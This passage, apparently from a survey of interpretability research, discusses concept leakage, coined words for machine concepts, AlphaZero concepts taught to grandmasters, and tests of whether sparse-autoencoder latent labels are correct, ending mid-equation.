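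The researchers' own model, GlanceNet, leaked about 2% on the digits and a negligible amount on the sprites. It is the same autoencoder with an extra step that rejects images unlike those in training. In the experiments, the model guessed at random on rejected images. It rejected about 85% of the digit images, which would by itself cut a score of 30% to 4.5%. So most of the reduction probably came from the extra step, with the latents underneath still leaking. The step is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't make the labels on the latents any more accurate.

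In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues gave leakage a general definition. They first break any correlation between the labelled concepts and the unrelated factors by setting the unrelated factors directly. Leakage is then the gain in predicting a label $y$, which depends only on the unrelated factors, from seeing the latents $m$:

$$\Lambda = \max_q \mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid m)] - \max_r \mathbb{E}[\log r(y)].$$

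Here $q$ is the best predictor that uses the latents, and $r$ is the best predictor that does not. The paper proves that if the concepts can vary independently, aligned latents have no leakage. So the sprite latents must have stopped being aligned once the sprites left the centre. Position hardly varied during training, so training did not push the models to ignore it.

The paper also says that leakage can be zero only if the latents contain no information about the unrelated factors. This claim is too strong. Suppose the latents record a sprite's horizontal position, and $y$ depends only on its vertical position, which varies independently. Leakage is then zero for $y$, although the latents contain information they should not. A researcher would have to try several labels before concluding that a latent contains no information about unrelated factors.

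Leakage can occur on familiar images too. Havasi and colleagues described a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only "has a tail" and "has fur", which are true of both. Suppose the tail latent is usually 0.93 for cats and 0.97 for dogs. Both values mean "yes", but the difference reveals which animal it is. Havasi and colleagues attributed this to using continuous values for yes-or-no concepts. Marconato and colleagues attributed it to misalignment, since a latent that responded only to tails would have the same value for both animals. Under either explanation, measuring how accurately the model identifies tails would not reveal the leakage.

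### New words for machine concepts

Marconato and colleagues' conditions start from the concepts a person already has, but a model may be useful because it has concepts that people lack. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and went on to win the game. If a concept needs an existing name, then whatever pattern led to that move was not a concept, and a researcher working from a list of human concepts would never look for it.

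Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should coin new words for machine concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where the two seem to agree. In 2017 OpenAI reported a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, such as "sentiment$_M$", to remind researchers that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. They think the familiar word encourages confirmation bias.

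Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word is useful even if a long description in existing words may be able to express the same thing. They compare relying on such descriptions to describing a house every time one wants to mention it. A short word also combines with others, as in "houseboat". They expect useful words to be neither too specific nor too general. English, for example, has no word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, because nobody would need it more than once.

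They also separate naming a concept from understanding it. A new word lets people refer to something they do not yet understand, but it succeeds only if they are able to learn the concept. This idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what learners can do with help but not alone.

To show how this might work, researchers added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google, and trained only the vector that represents it, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One new word stood for variety. When repeatedly asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the unmodified model mostly said 5 or 7, and had about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen number within 100 guesses. The new word raised that chance substantially.

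Hewitt and colleagues trained another word to convey a concept in the opposite direction, from the model to people, using answers that Gemma itself had rated highly or poorly. With the new word in place of "good", requests for "extremely good" answers produced answers that Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, while requests for "extremely not good" answers produced ones it rated 3.2. Gemma sometimes refused the second kind of request, which fits the low ratings it gave to refusals. People learned a little about the model's standards from this.

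A follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), shows how easily a shared word can mislead. The researchers trained new words for seven simple properties of answers, such as flattery and brevity, and asked the model what the words meant. They then put each reply into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples. The model's longer descriptions closed 83%, and its best one-word synonyms closed 39%.

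"Lack" was one synonym for a word trained on single-sentence answers. No English speaker would guess that a "lack answer" is a short one, but asking Gemma for one cut its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. Controlling a model with a word therefore doesn't show that the word means the same thing to the model as it does to people.

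Most of these properties already had ordinary names, so the experiments are better evidence that people can supply a concept to a model than that they can learn a new one from it.

### Teaching grandmasters

Chess offers better evidence about learning from a model, because people have a rich vocabulary for it and the best programs are much stronger than any person. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts still correspond closely to its representations. But a strong program may use more than human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts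 such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50–65% from deeper ones.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people lack. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", a minimal piece of information that helps someone solve a task. For each concept, they looked for a sparse direction in AlphaZero's representations along which positions from the continuation its search selected scored higher than positions from an inferior continuation.

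This produced many candidate concepts. The first of two filters removed the 97.6% that could not be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. The second removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not account for those concepts consistently better than human games did.

The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

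| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but the result is less certain than the paper suggests.

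In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in one move. AlphaZero took two moves to reach the same square, and on the way provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn. The advance left a small weakness that later made it worth giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade players normally avoid. The grandmaster who studied this concept got none of four puzzles right before studying it and two of four afterwards, and called one of the ideas "not natural".

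The grandmasters may have learned specific concepts, or they may just have started to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they think top players already look for such moves. Their test on the weaker version of AlphaZero gives some reason for concern, because training on one concept's puzzles also improved its play in unrelated positions. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

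Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, nobody has said precisely what they are. The researchers describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any such label oversimplifies. They also admit it is not obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common.

### Functional concept proxies

The philosopher Florian Boge would hesitate to say that AlphaZero has concepts at all. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) takes concepts to be mental representations that explain what people and animals can do. Someone with the concept of a dog can recognise one and also infer that it might respond to "sit". Boge argues that a neural network may have a functional concept proxy, which plays the same causal role as a concept in certain tasks but not in others.

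Boge gives two reasons for not calling these proxies concepts. First, some uses of concepts, such as imagining a triangle to see how its angles change, seem to involve conscious experience, and there is little evidence that the networks are conscious. Second, people keep enriching a concept by connecting it to others, whereas training a network to reduce one measure of error does not obviously produce that flexibility. Boge expected the case that networks have real concepts to grow stronger as they took in more kinds of input, which they now do.

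The definition is very permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", though only because an engineer designed it that way. Boge thinks neural networks are special because they develop proxies by themselves, including some for features that people have no concept of.

Boge calls the result the Actually Smart Hans Problem. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner, and researchers use its name for models that succeed through accidental patterns in their data. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a model succeeds because it has found a real pattern that nobody understands. The paper opens with a remark that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had improved people's predictions without directly improving their understanding of how a protein's sequence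 determines its shape.

These cases are hard to fit to Boge's definition, because a proxy has to play the role of some mental representation, and here nobody has that representation. They fit the working definition more easily. If a concept is a property of the item, a network can represent a property of proteins before any biologist has thought of it. But the property must also be meaningful, and it is hard to see how it could be meaningful to people who have never thought of it.

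### Learnable instead of nameable

If a concept had to have an existing name, what counts as a concept would depend on vocabulary, and the V shape would have become one only when someone described it. The requirement is also easy to meet, since anyone can coin a word. A researcher could call whatever activates latent L "L-ish" without understanding it any better. The grandmasters, by contrast, seem to have had some grasp of AlphaZero's ideas but no words for them.

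Defining a "meaningful" property as one that a person could learn to recognise fails for the same reason as "predictable" did. The definition would probably include AlphaZero's plans and the biology of apples, but it would also include properties based on the first letters of a review's words. Schut and colleagues avoid this by also requiring a concept to be useful for a task. A study then has to say which task, and a property can be a concept for one task but not for another.

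"Learnable in principle" is also as hard to disprove as explanatory optimism. A testable version would specify the learners, the lessons and the time allowed, and test the learners on new items. By that standard, if a grandmaster's score on a concept fell, the concept was not learnable in that study. It might still be learnable from better puzzles, and with only four puzzles before the lessons and four after, the fall might be due to chance.

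The greatest drawback is losing the ability to identify errors. Someone who already has the concept of a noise complaint can notice that L misses R4. Someone who learns "L-ish" from the reviews that activate L has no independent standard, so no review can count as misclassified by L, and the working definition loses its mild realism. The grandmasters' puzzles had the same problem, because the correct move was defined as the one AlphaZero chose.

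In chess, the result of the game provides a check outside the model, because a plan that AlphaZero rates highly can still lose. A new concept drawn from hotel reviews would need a similar check. For example, people who had learned the concept might be better than others at predicting which guests would ask for a refund.

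## Tests of whether a latent means what its label says

Whichever definition of a concept a study adopts, it usually labels a latent, for example calling L "noise complaints", and readers need to know whether the label is right. Researchers have checked labels by asking people, by asking language models, by comparing latents with labelled data, and by changing the items or the model. A latent with the wrong label can still pass several of these tests.

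### Finding the word that does not belong

One of the older tests was designed for topic models, which were popular long before sparse autoencoders. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic is a list of probabilities for words. One topic might give high probability to "loud", "walls", "traffic", "sleep" and "noise". Researchers usually judged these models by the probability they assigned to documents left out of training, and assumed that people could make sense of the topics.

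In 2009, Chang and colleagues tested that assumption with a task called word intrusion. They took a topic's five most probable words, added a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and shuffled the six. If the topic is coherent, people should easily spot the intruder, such as "breakfast" in the list above. If it isn't, they can only guess, and will be right about one time in six. Some models that fitted held-out text better had less coherent topics.

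Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test of four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

Joshi and colleagues cite the work on topic models as a case where labels impose meaning on arbitrary clusters. The intrusion task avoids this problem because participants don't have to name the topic, but for the same reason it cannot show that a name is right. People would pick out "breakfast" as the intruder whether the topic was noise complaints, noise in general or bad nights.

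### Recovering a name from a list of words

A recent study also asked people for the name. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a library of 33,732 concepts to train a language model whose predictions pass through labelled concepts. One language model tagged millions of passages, software grouped nearly 14 million different tags into clusters, and another language model named the clusters. Tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up under one name. The researchers worried that a language model could write a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, and that a second model would then approve it.

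They therefore gave people the evidence without the name. For each concept $c$, they listed the words $w$ with the highest lift,

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)},$$

which measures how much more common a word is in passages with that concept than in all passages. If "earplugs" is one word in 1,000 in passages about noise and one in 50,000 overall, its lift is 50.

Nine people looked at the word lists for 100 concepts, wrote a name for each, and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. Of their ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, and 17% were 1 or 2. Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

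| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| The language model, for this concept | 3.98 |
| Another person, for this concept | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject classification | 2.08 |
| A deliberately vague filler | 1.62 |

The language model's names were based on the tags, while people wrote theirs from the word lists alone. But the raters also saw only the word lists, which if anything should have favoured the people's names. The language model's advantage was also larger for clear lists (about 0.5 points) than for confusing ones (0.22), as we would expect if its names described something real.

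This is good evidence that the naming method works, though the 34 concepts are only about 0.1% of the library. It is weaker evidence that a name is exactly right because, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, people judged the names against words and not whole passages. A word list with "loud", "noise" and "quiet" near the top fits the name "noise complaints" well, even if half the passages praise the silence.

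A good name also has to be applied to the right passages. A smaller network assigned the library's concepts to new passages, and a language model rated how strongly each concept was present. The average rating was 2.94 out of 5, just below "moderately present" (3).

### Labels written and scored by language models

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of latents, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They give it passages that activate a latent, with the activations marked, and prompt it to describe what the passages have in common. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 this way would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

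A language model then scores the label by using it to predict activations on other text. In simulation scoring, the model estimates the activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the real activations. In detection scoring, it predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked by special characters, and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

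According to Joshi and colleagues, a high score for a label shows that the description distinguishes text that activates the latent from text that does not. It does not show that the latent stands for the concept described, or that it affects the model's behaviour.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the latent may respond to nothing coherent or to something coherent that the language model failed to describe. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that the usual procedure makes it hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the latent. They adapted existing methods to assess interpretability without first writing an explanation. This avoids the problem, but a manager can't use a test without a label to check whether "noise complaints" is the right one.

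### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

If labels show what a network has learned, labels for an untrained network should score badly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions that had random weights. One was the model before training. In the others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, either throughout the network or everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter and leave the network.

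They also needed a case in which labels should fail. To create one, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so even two occurrences of "hotel" had unrelated vectors.

The researchers trained autoencoders on all the versions, sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the labels. The score was the chance that the scoring model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The random networks scored much closer to the trained ones than to the control with fresh vectors. This pattern held across model sizes and for some autoencoders trained on ten times as much text.

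The examples suggest why. In an untrained network, one latent activated on "trainers" in a passage about tennis coaches, a passage about medical simulators and a passage about running shoes. It responded to the token, whatever the token meant. Even a random network gives "trainers" the same starting vector every time, and later layers do not destroy all of that regularity. Suppose the starting vectors are mixtures of a few active features, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

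$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a different mixture of the same few features. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were.

To separate latents like the one for "trainers" from more abstract ones, they measured how widely each latent spreads its activation over the vocabulary. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

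$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

The entropy of a latent's activation across tokens is 0 bits if the latent responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in the random models it generally stayed lower and did not rise. In the largest trained model, some latents had both high entropy and good labels. In the random versions, labels tended to get worse as entropy rose.

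The label scores also barely changed with the quality of the autoencoder. For the billion-parameter model, the researchers trained very small autoencoders that reconstructed the representations clearly worse than their standard ones, but the labels for their latents scored about as well.

*Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper, summarises replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers. They accepted the results but attributed them partly to the particular labelling procedure. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score does not show that a network has learned anything interesting. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

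If a latent responds to the word "small", a fair scoring method should give the label "the word 'small'" a high score, even in a random network. That score is not evidence of learning. Comparison with a random network can therefore check what a study infers from its scores, but it cannot settle whether a particular label is correct. Gerasimov and colleagues' test of recurrence cannot settle that either, although it did separate trained from random weights.

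### Changing one attribute of a picture

Researchers can separate properties that usually occur together by changing one and keeping the others fixed. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this with pictures in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, after matching latents to properties that people had labelled.

They trained autoencoders with between 128 and 4,096 latents on representations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The labels came from two public collections, one of bird photographs labeled with 312 attributes, such as breast pattern, and one of everyday scenes labeled with 80 kinds of object.

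For each label, their procedure picks the latent that fits best, sets aside the pictures it accounts for, and looks for another to fit the rest. In most tests it stopped after three latents, or earlier if the next one did not improve F1. A group counts as active if any of its latents is active, whereas Zhang and colleagues required all of them to be. In the hotel example, suppose a second latent, M, is active only on R4. The group of L and M is then active on R1 to R5, which raises F1 for "noise complaints" from 0.75 to 0.89. Adding latents can fill gaps like R4 but cannot remove wrong items like R5. The procedure therefore tends to do best when it picks latents with few wrong items, even if each misses many right ones.

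Groups matched the labels better than single latents did, though both fell well short of probes trained with the labels on the bird photographs. A larger autoencoder has more chances to match a label by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score an untrained autoencoder gets under the same procedure.

For the second test, they had an image-editing model change one attribute of a bird, such as turning a plain breast spotted, while keeping its pose and background. In the everyday scenes they removed one kind of object. This produced 2,933 usable pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The score for the birds is

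$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the group of latents matched to the added attribute, counting +1 when the group switches on and −1 when it switches off. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the attribute that the edit removed. If the "spotted" group switches on in 60% of pairs and off in 10%, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5. If the "plain" group switches off in 40% and on in 10%, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.3, and the score is 0.8 out of a possible 2. For the scenes, where nothing is added, the first term is zero.

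Both tests distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones and from random activations. The editing score was almost zero for untrained autoencoders and random activations. Several existing measures failed to make these distinctions. Scores for how closely the images that most strongly activate a latent resemble one another hardly changed. Scores for how well an autoencoder preserves the neighbourhoods of the original representation were higher for untrained autoencoders than for trained ones.

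The two tests sometimes disagreed. For Top-K autoencoders on the bird photographs, the match with human labels improved as the number of latents grew to 2,048, while the editing score peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, better matching did not predict a better editing score. Perhaps some latents in large autoencoders respond to a species that usually has a spotted breast. Such a latent would match the label "spotted breast" on ordinary photographs but stay inactive when an editor paints spots on a bird of another species. Klotz and colleagues recommend using both tests and autoencoders of moderate size.

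The editing test is the strongest of those described so far, because it can expose a label that succeeds only by coincidence. But its reliability depends on the quality of the edits. When the researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that their software had not flagged as suspicious, they rejected about 11% of the sample. The test also covers only properties that somebody has labelled and, like a probe's accuracy, doesn't show whether the model uses what the latent represents.

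### From a shovel to a yellow shovel

Editing text is easier, since a researcher can just add a word. If latents stand for separate concepts, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should activate latents for yellow and leave those for shovel active, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

In an August 2026 study, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 chains of phrases. Each chain starts with a noun in the sentence "This is a shovel" and adds up to five adjectives, one at a time. The researchers look only at the noun's own tokens. If $S_0$ is the set of latents active there at the start, and $S_k$ the set after $k$ adjectives, the share of latents lost is

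$$\frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}.$$

If 40 latents are active for "shovel" and 10 of them are inactive for "yellow shovel", the share that became inactive is a quarter, regardless of how many new latents became active.

Bolik and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between how much people thought the meaning had changed and how much the set of active latents had changed. In artificial data built from known features, by contrast, a wide enough autoencoder responded to two features together with roughly the latents it used for each separately. A Top-K autoencoder cannot do this in general, because each new active latent has to displace an old one.

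They also compared the sets of latents active for different words, dividing the number two words share by the number active for either. Across most categories, a word's overlap with its category name had almost no correlation with people's ratings of typicality. If overlap tracked typicality, we might expect "robin" to share more latents with "bird" than "penguin" does, since people consider a robin a more typical bird. The overlaps did recover broad categories, such as birds, but no better than the original representations.

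These results are evidence against reading the active latents as a list of the concepts in a text, but they are weaker evidence about any one label. The latents that turn off when "yellow" is added may include the one labelled "shovel", which would be a serious failure, or they may respond to a noun with no adjective in front of it, in which case they should turn off. The overlap measure also treats every active latent equally, so a faint response to grammar counts as much as a strong response to birds. Finding out whether a label is wrong requires checking which latents turned off.

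### Coffee and coffins

In January 2026, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt reported in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that they had tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results on sparse autoencoders, using openly available ones for Llama 3.1 8B. They examined individual latents and adopted two conditions from Freiesleben that resemble Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature. A latent must respond to its concept in the input, and changing the latent must change the concept's role in the output.

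In the case that gave the paper its title, a latent for coffee also activated on coffins. The two words share their first four letters but have unrelated meanings. Zhang and colleagues examined a latent for "b" with a similar fault. It also responded to words with a "b" in the middle.

An automated score can miss such a fault. Suppose 2% of the tokens that activate a "coffee" latent are about coffins. A random sample of 50 activating tokens then has a 36% chance of containing none of them ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). If one turns up, it will barely lower the score. And if the label comes from the strongest activations, weaker ones on coffins will not affect the label. An auditor who tries words that look like "coffee" will find the fault at once, though a handful of such cases cannot show how common it is.

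Freiesleben's second condition calls for a different test, called steering, in which researchers raise or lower a latent and watch the output. Anthropic has used steering to check its labels. In one demonstration, researchers set a latent labeled "transit infrastructure" to five times its highest normal value and asked the model for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. The model's answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

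Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic steering but found that it depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing latents on similar themes. A failed attempt at steering is weak evidence against a label because another layer or strength might have worked. A success is better evidence, but it may not separate similar labels, since an answer about bridges would fit "bridges" at least as well as "transit infrastructure". Something can also control a model under a misleading name, as the machine-only synonym "lack" showed.

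### Testing "noise complaints" on latent L

Suppose L responds to words for sound, as the eight reviews suggest, but a researcher does not know this and tests the label "noise complaints".

L would probably pass the tests based on word lists. Its words might include "loud", "noise", "quiet" and "traffic", so people would spot "breakfast" as an intruder. If people were asked to name L, some would write "noise complaints" and others "noise", and raters would accept either.

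The automated score depends on which reviews are sampled. In the eight reviews, a scoring model that applied the label perfectly would rank a review that activates L above one that does not 75% of the time, counting ties as half. If the inactive examples were random hotel reviews, few would be complaints like R4, and the score would rise to almost 88%. The label "uses a word for sound" would score 100% on either sample, but the researcher would have to think of that label to find this out. A network with random weights might well contain a latent for the single word "loud", but it would be less likely to contain one that responded to "loud", "quiet" and "traffic" alike. Comparing L with the latents of such a network might therefore show that training had shaped L, but not which of the two labels was right.

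Matching L against human labels gives the modest F1 of 0.75 reported earlier, which should make the researcher suspicious of L's label. Testing L on edited reviews would be more decisive.

| Edit | L should, if it means "noise complaints" | L would, if it responds to words for sound |
|---|---|---|
| R1: change "the bar was loud" to "the bar was never loud" | Switch off | Stay on |
| R4: change "the wedding party" to "the noisy wedding party" | Stay on | Switch from off to on |
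| R6: add "we lay awake until the party downstairs left" | Switch on | Stay off |
| R1: delete everything about the bar | Switch off | Switch off |

The label "noise complaints" fails on the first three edits and passes on the last, because deleting the complaint also deletes the word "loud". An image editor that removes a whole car from a street scene makes the same kind of edit as the last one. The label could look excellent after a thousand such deletions, even though one edit like the first would put it in doubt.

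A researcher checking for look-alikes would add phrases such as "loud wallpaper" and "sound advice". L might respond to both, which would also cast doubt on the label "uses a word for sound" if the researcher meant the word's sense, not its spelling.

Steering results are the hardest to predict. If raising L makes the model take stars off a review, that fits the label "noise complaints". But most guests who write "loud" are complaining, so the model may have learned to take off stars for the word itself. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher could switch L off in a review that says the bar was never loud. If the predicted rating goes up, L had been lowering it even though the guest was praising the hotel.

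## What each definition allows a study to claim

Suppose the researcher switches latent L off while the model processes 500 hotel reviews, and the predicted ratings rise by 0.3 stars on average. "The model has a concept of noise" is a much stronger claim than "Switching L off raised the predicted ratings of these reviews," which only reports the result. Whether the experiment supports the stronger claim depends partly on what "concept" means and partly on whether the claim is about a correlation, the effect of a change, or what would have happened in a particular case.

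### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues classify claims about models using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher level. Their main example is refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request.

A claim of association is about whether the model's activations predict refusal. With $h$ for the representation and $y$ for the output, it says that

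$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y).$$

An accurate probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. For a claim about intervention, the researcher sets the representation to some value $\tilde{h}$ and looks for a change in how often the model refuses:

$$p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde{h})) \neq p(y).$$

The "do" marks a value the researcher imposed. A positive result supports a claim about the prompts and changes tested. It does not show that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal, or that the same change will work against new jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as what change to the model's activations would have made it refuse a particular harmful prompt that it complied with. The same change may not work for any other prompt.

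Elazar and colleagues' work on BERT shows why the first two definitions differ. They removed information about linguistic properties from BERT's representations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy in reading a property did not indicate how much BERT relied on that property.

The third rung is less clear. Joshi and colleagues say that a counterfactual claim needs a structural model specifying what stays fixed, and that replacing activations does not supply one. This seems too strict for claims about the activations themselves. Researchers know every weight of an open model, and once they fix any random choices, the same input always produces the same output. They can therefore rerun review R1 with L set to zero and see what the model would have predicted. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to support. "The model would have given R1 four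 stars if it hadn't taken it for a noise complaint" follows from the rerun only if L carries that content, carries nothing else, and is the only part of the model that carries it.

Joshi and colleagues also want a study to state its estimand, the exact quantity it is trying to measure. For L, this might be the average change in predicted rating when L is set to zero, across all the English reviews on one website. The study should also state its intervention class, the kinds of change it considers. Setting L to zero, doubling it and deleting words from the review are different interventions and may have different effects. The study should also describe the equivalence class, the set of explanations that fit its evidence equally well. If most reviews with words for sound are complaints, then "L carries complaints" and "L carries words for sound" both predict a rise in ratings when L is set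 to zero, so the experiment can measure the size of the effect without establishing what L means.

### Concepts as affordances

Which explanations a researcher can tell apart depends on what the researcher can do. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking or weighing, but anyone with a magnet can. They borrow the psychologist James Gibson's word "affordance", which means what something makes possible for whoever interacts with it. Since nobody has a list of the true variables behind a language model, they propose asking which distinctions a representation affords under the available interactions, instead of whether it recovers those variables.

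A researcher who can only collect hotel reviews may never separate complaints from words for sound, but one who can edit the reviews can do so quickly. Suppose a latent is active on honest texts and inactive on dishonest ones, but in the sample all the honest texts are formal and all the dishonest ones are informal. The labels "honesty" and "formality" then fit the latent equally well. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a label applies to a latent only together with the set of texts used for comparison.

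This rule is sensible for writing up results, but as a definition of "concept" it has the awkward consequence that a model would gain concepts whenever researchers developed new tools. The filings example suggests a more realist view, since the magnetised filing was already magnetised before anyone tested it with a magnet.

### What three common methods support

Joshi and colleagues compare what researchers often want to conclude from three methods with what the evidence supports.

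| Method | The conclusion researchers want | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The latents correspond to a unique set of concepts | The latents are a sparse way of reconstructing the training data |
| Automated labels | The latent stands for the concept in its description | The description predicts when the latent is active on new text |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Removing this circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |

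Joshi and colleagues place all three conclusions on the counterfactual rung of the causal ladder. The evidence is associational for autoencoders and labels, and interventional for circuits. The ladder is not the best way to describe the problem with autoencoders. Showing that a set of latents is unique requires ruling out other sets that fit equally well, and no experiment on a single review would do that. In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues take this view of circuits, treating unsupported claims of uniqueness as a failure to exclude alternatives.

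A part of a circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose L and another latent, M, can each make the hotel model take off a star, and the model never takes off more than one. Switching L on in a neutral review lowers the rating, so L is sufficient. But switching L off in a review that activates both changes nothing, because M still lowers the rating, so L is not necessary. Either experiment alone could mislead a researcher, the first into thinking that L is the only mechanism and the second into thinking that it does nothing.

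Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often the wording went beyond the evidence. A language model rated the rung of each method and the rung implied by the claim's wording. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because researchers had intervened on some components and then called them "the circuit". Excluding cases that rested only on conventional phrases lowered the share to 47%.

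Both figures are uncertain. The share ranged from 34% to 66% when seven language models rated the same claims with the same instructions. The paper also classifies "encodes", one of the most common verbs, inconsistently. Its instructions to the raters treat the verb as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the results to call the field's findings untrustworthy. The study gives stronger evidence that researchers have not agreed on what their verbs mean than that any particular share of them exaggerate.

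### When a model represents a property

Philosophers have tried to say what it takes for a model to represent something. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) imagines that BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Testing this suggestion requires an account of what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, and to represent it incorrectly.

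Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property $Z$ in some task. The activations must carry information about $Z$, the model must use that information to do the task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent $Z$. Harding describes these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

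A successful probe establishes the first condition. The information that the activations carry is

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

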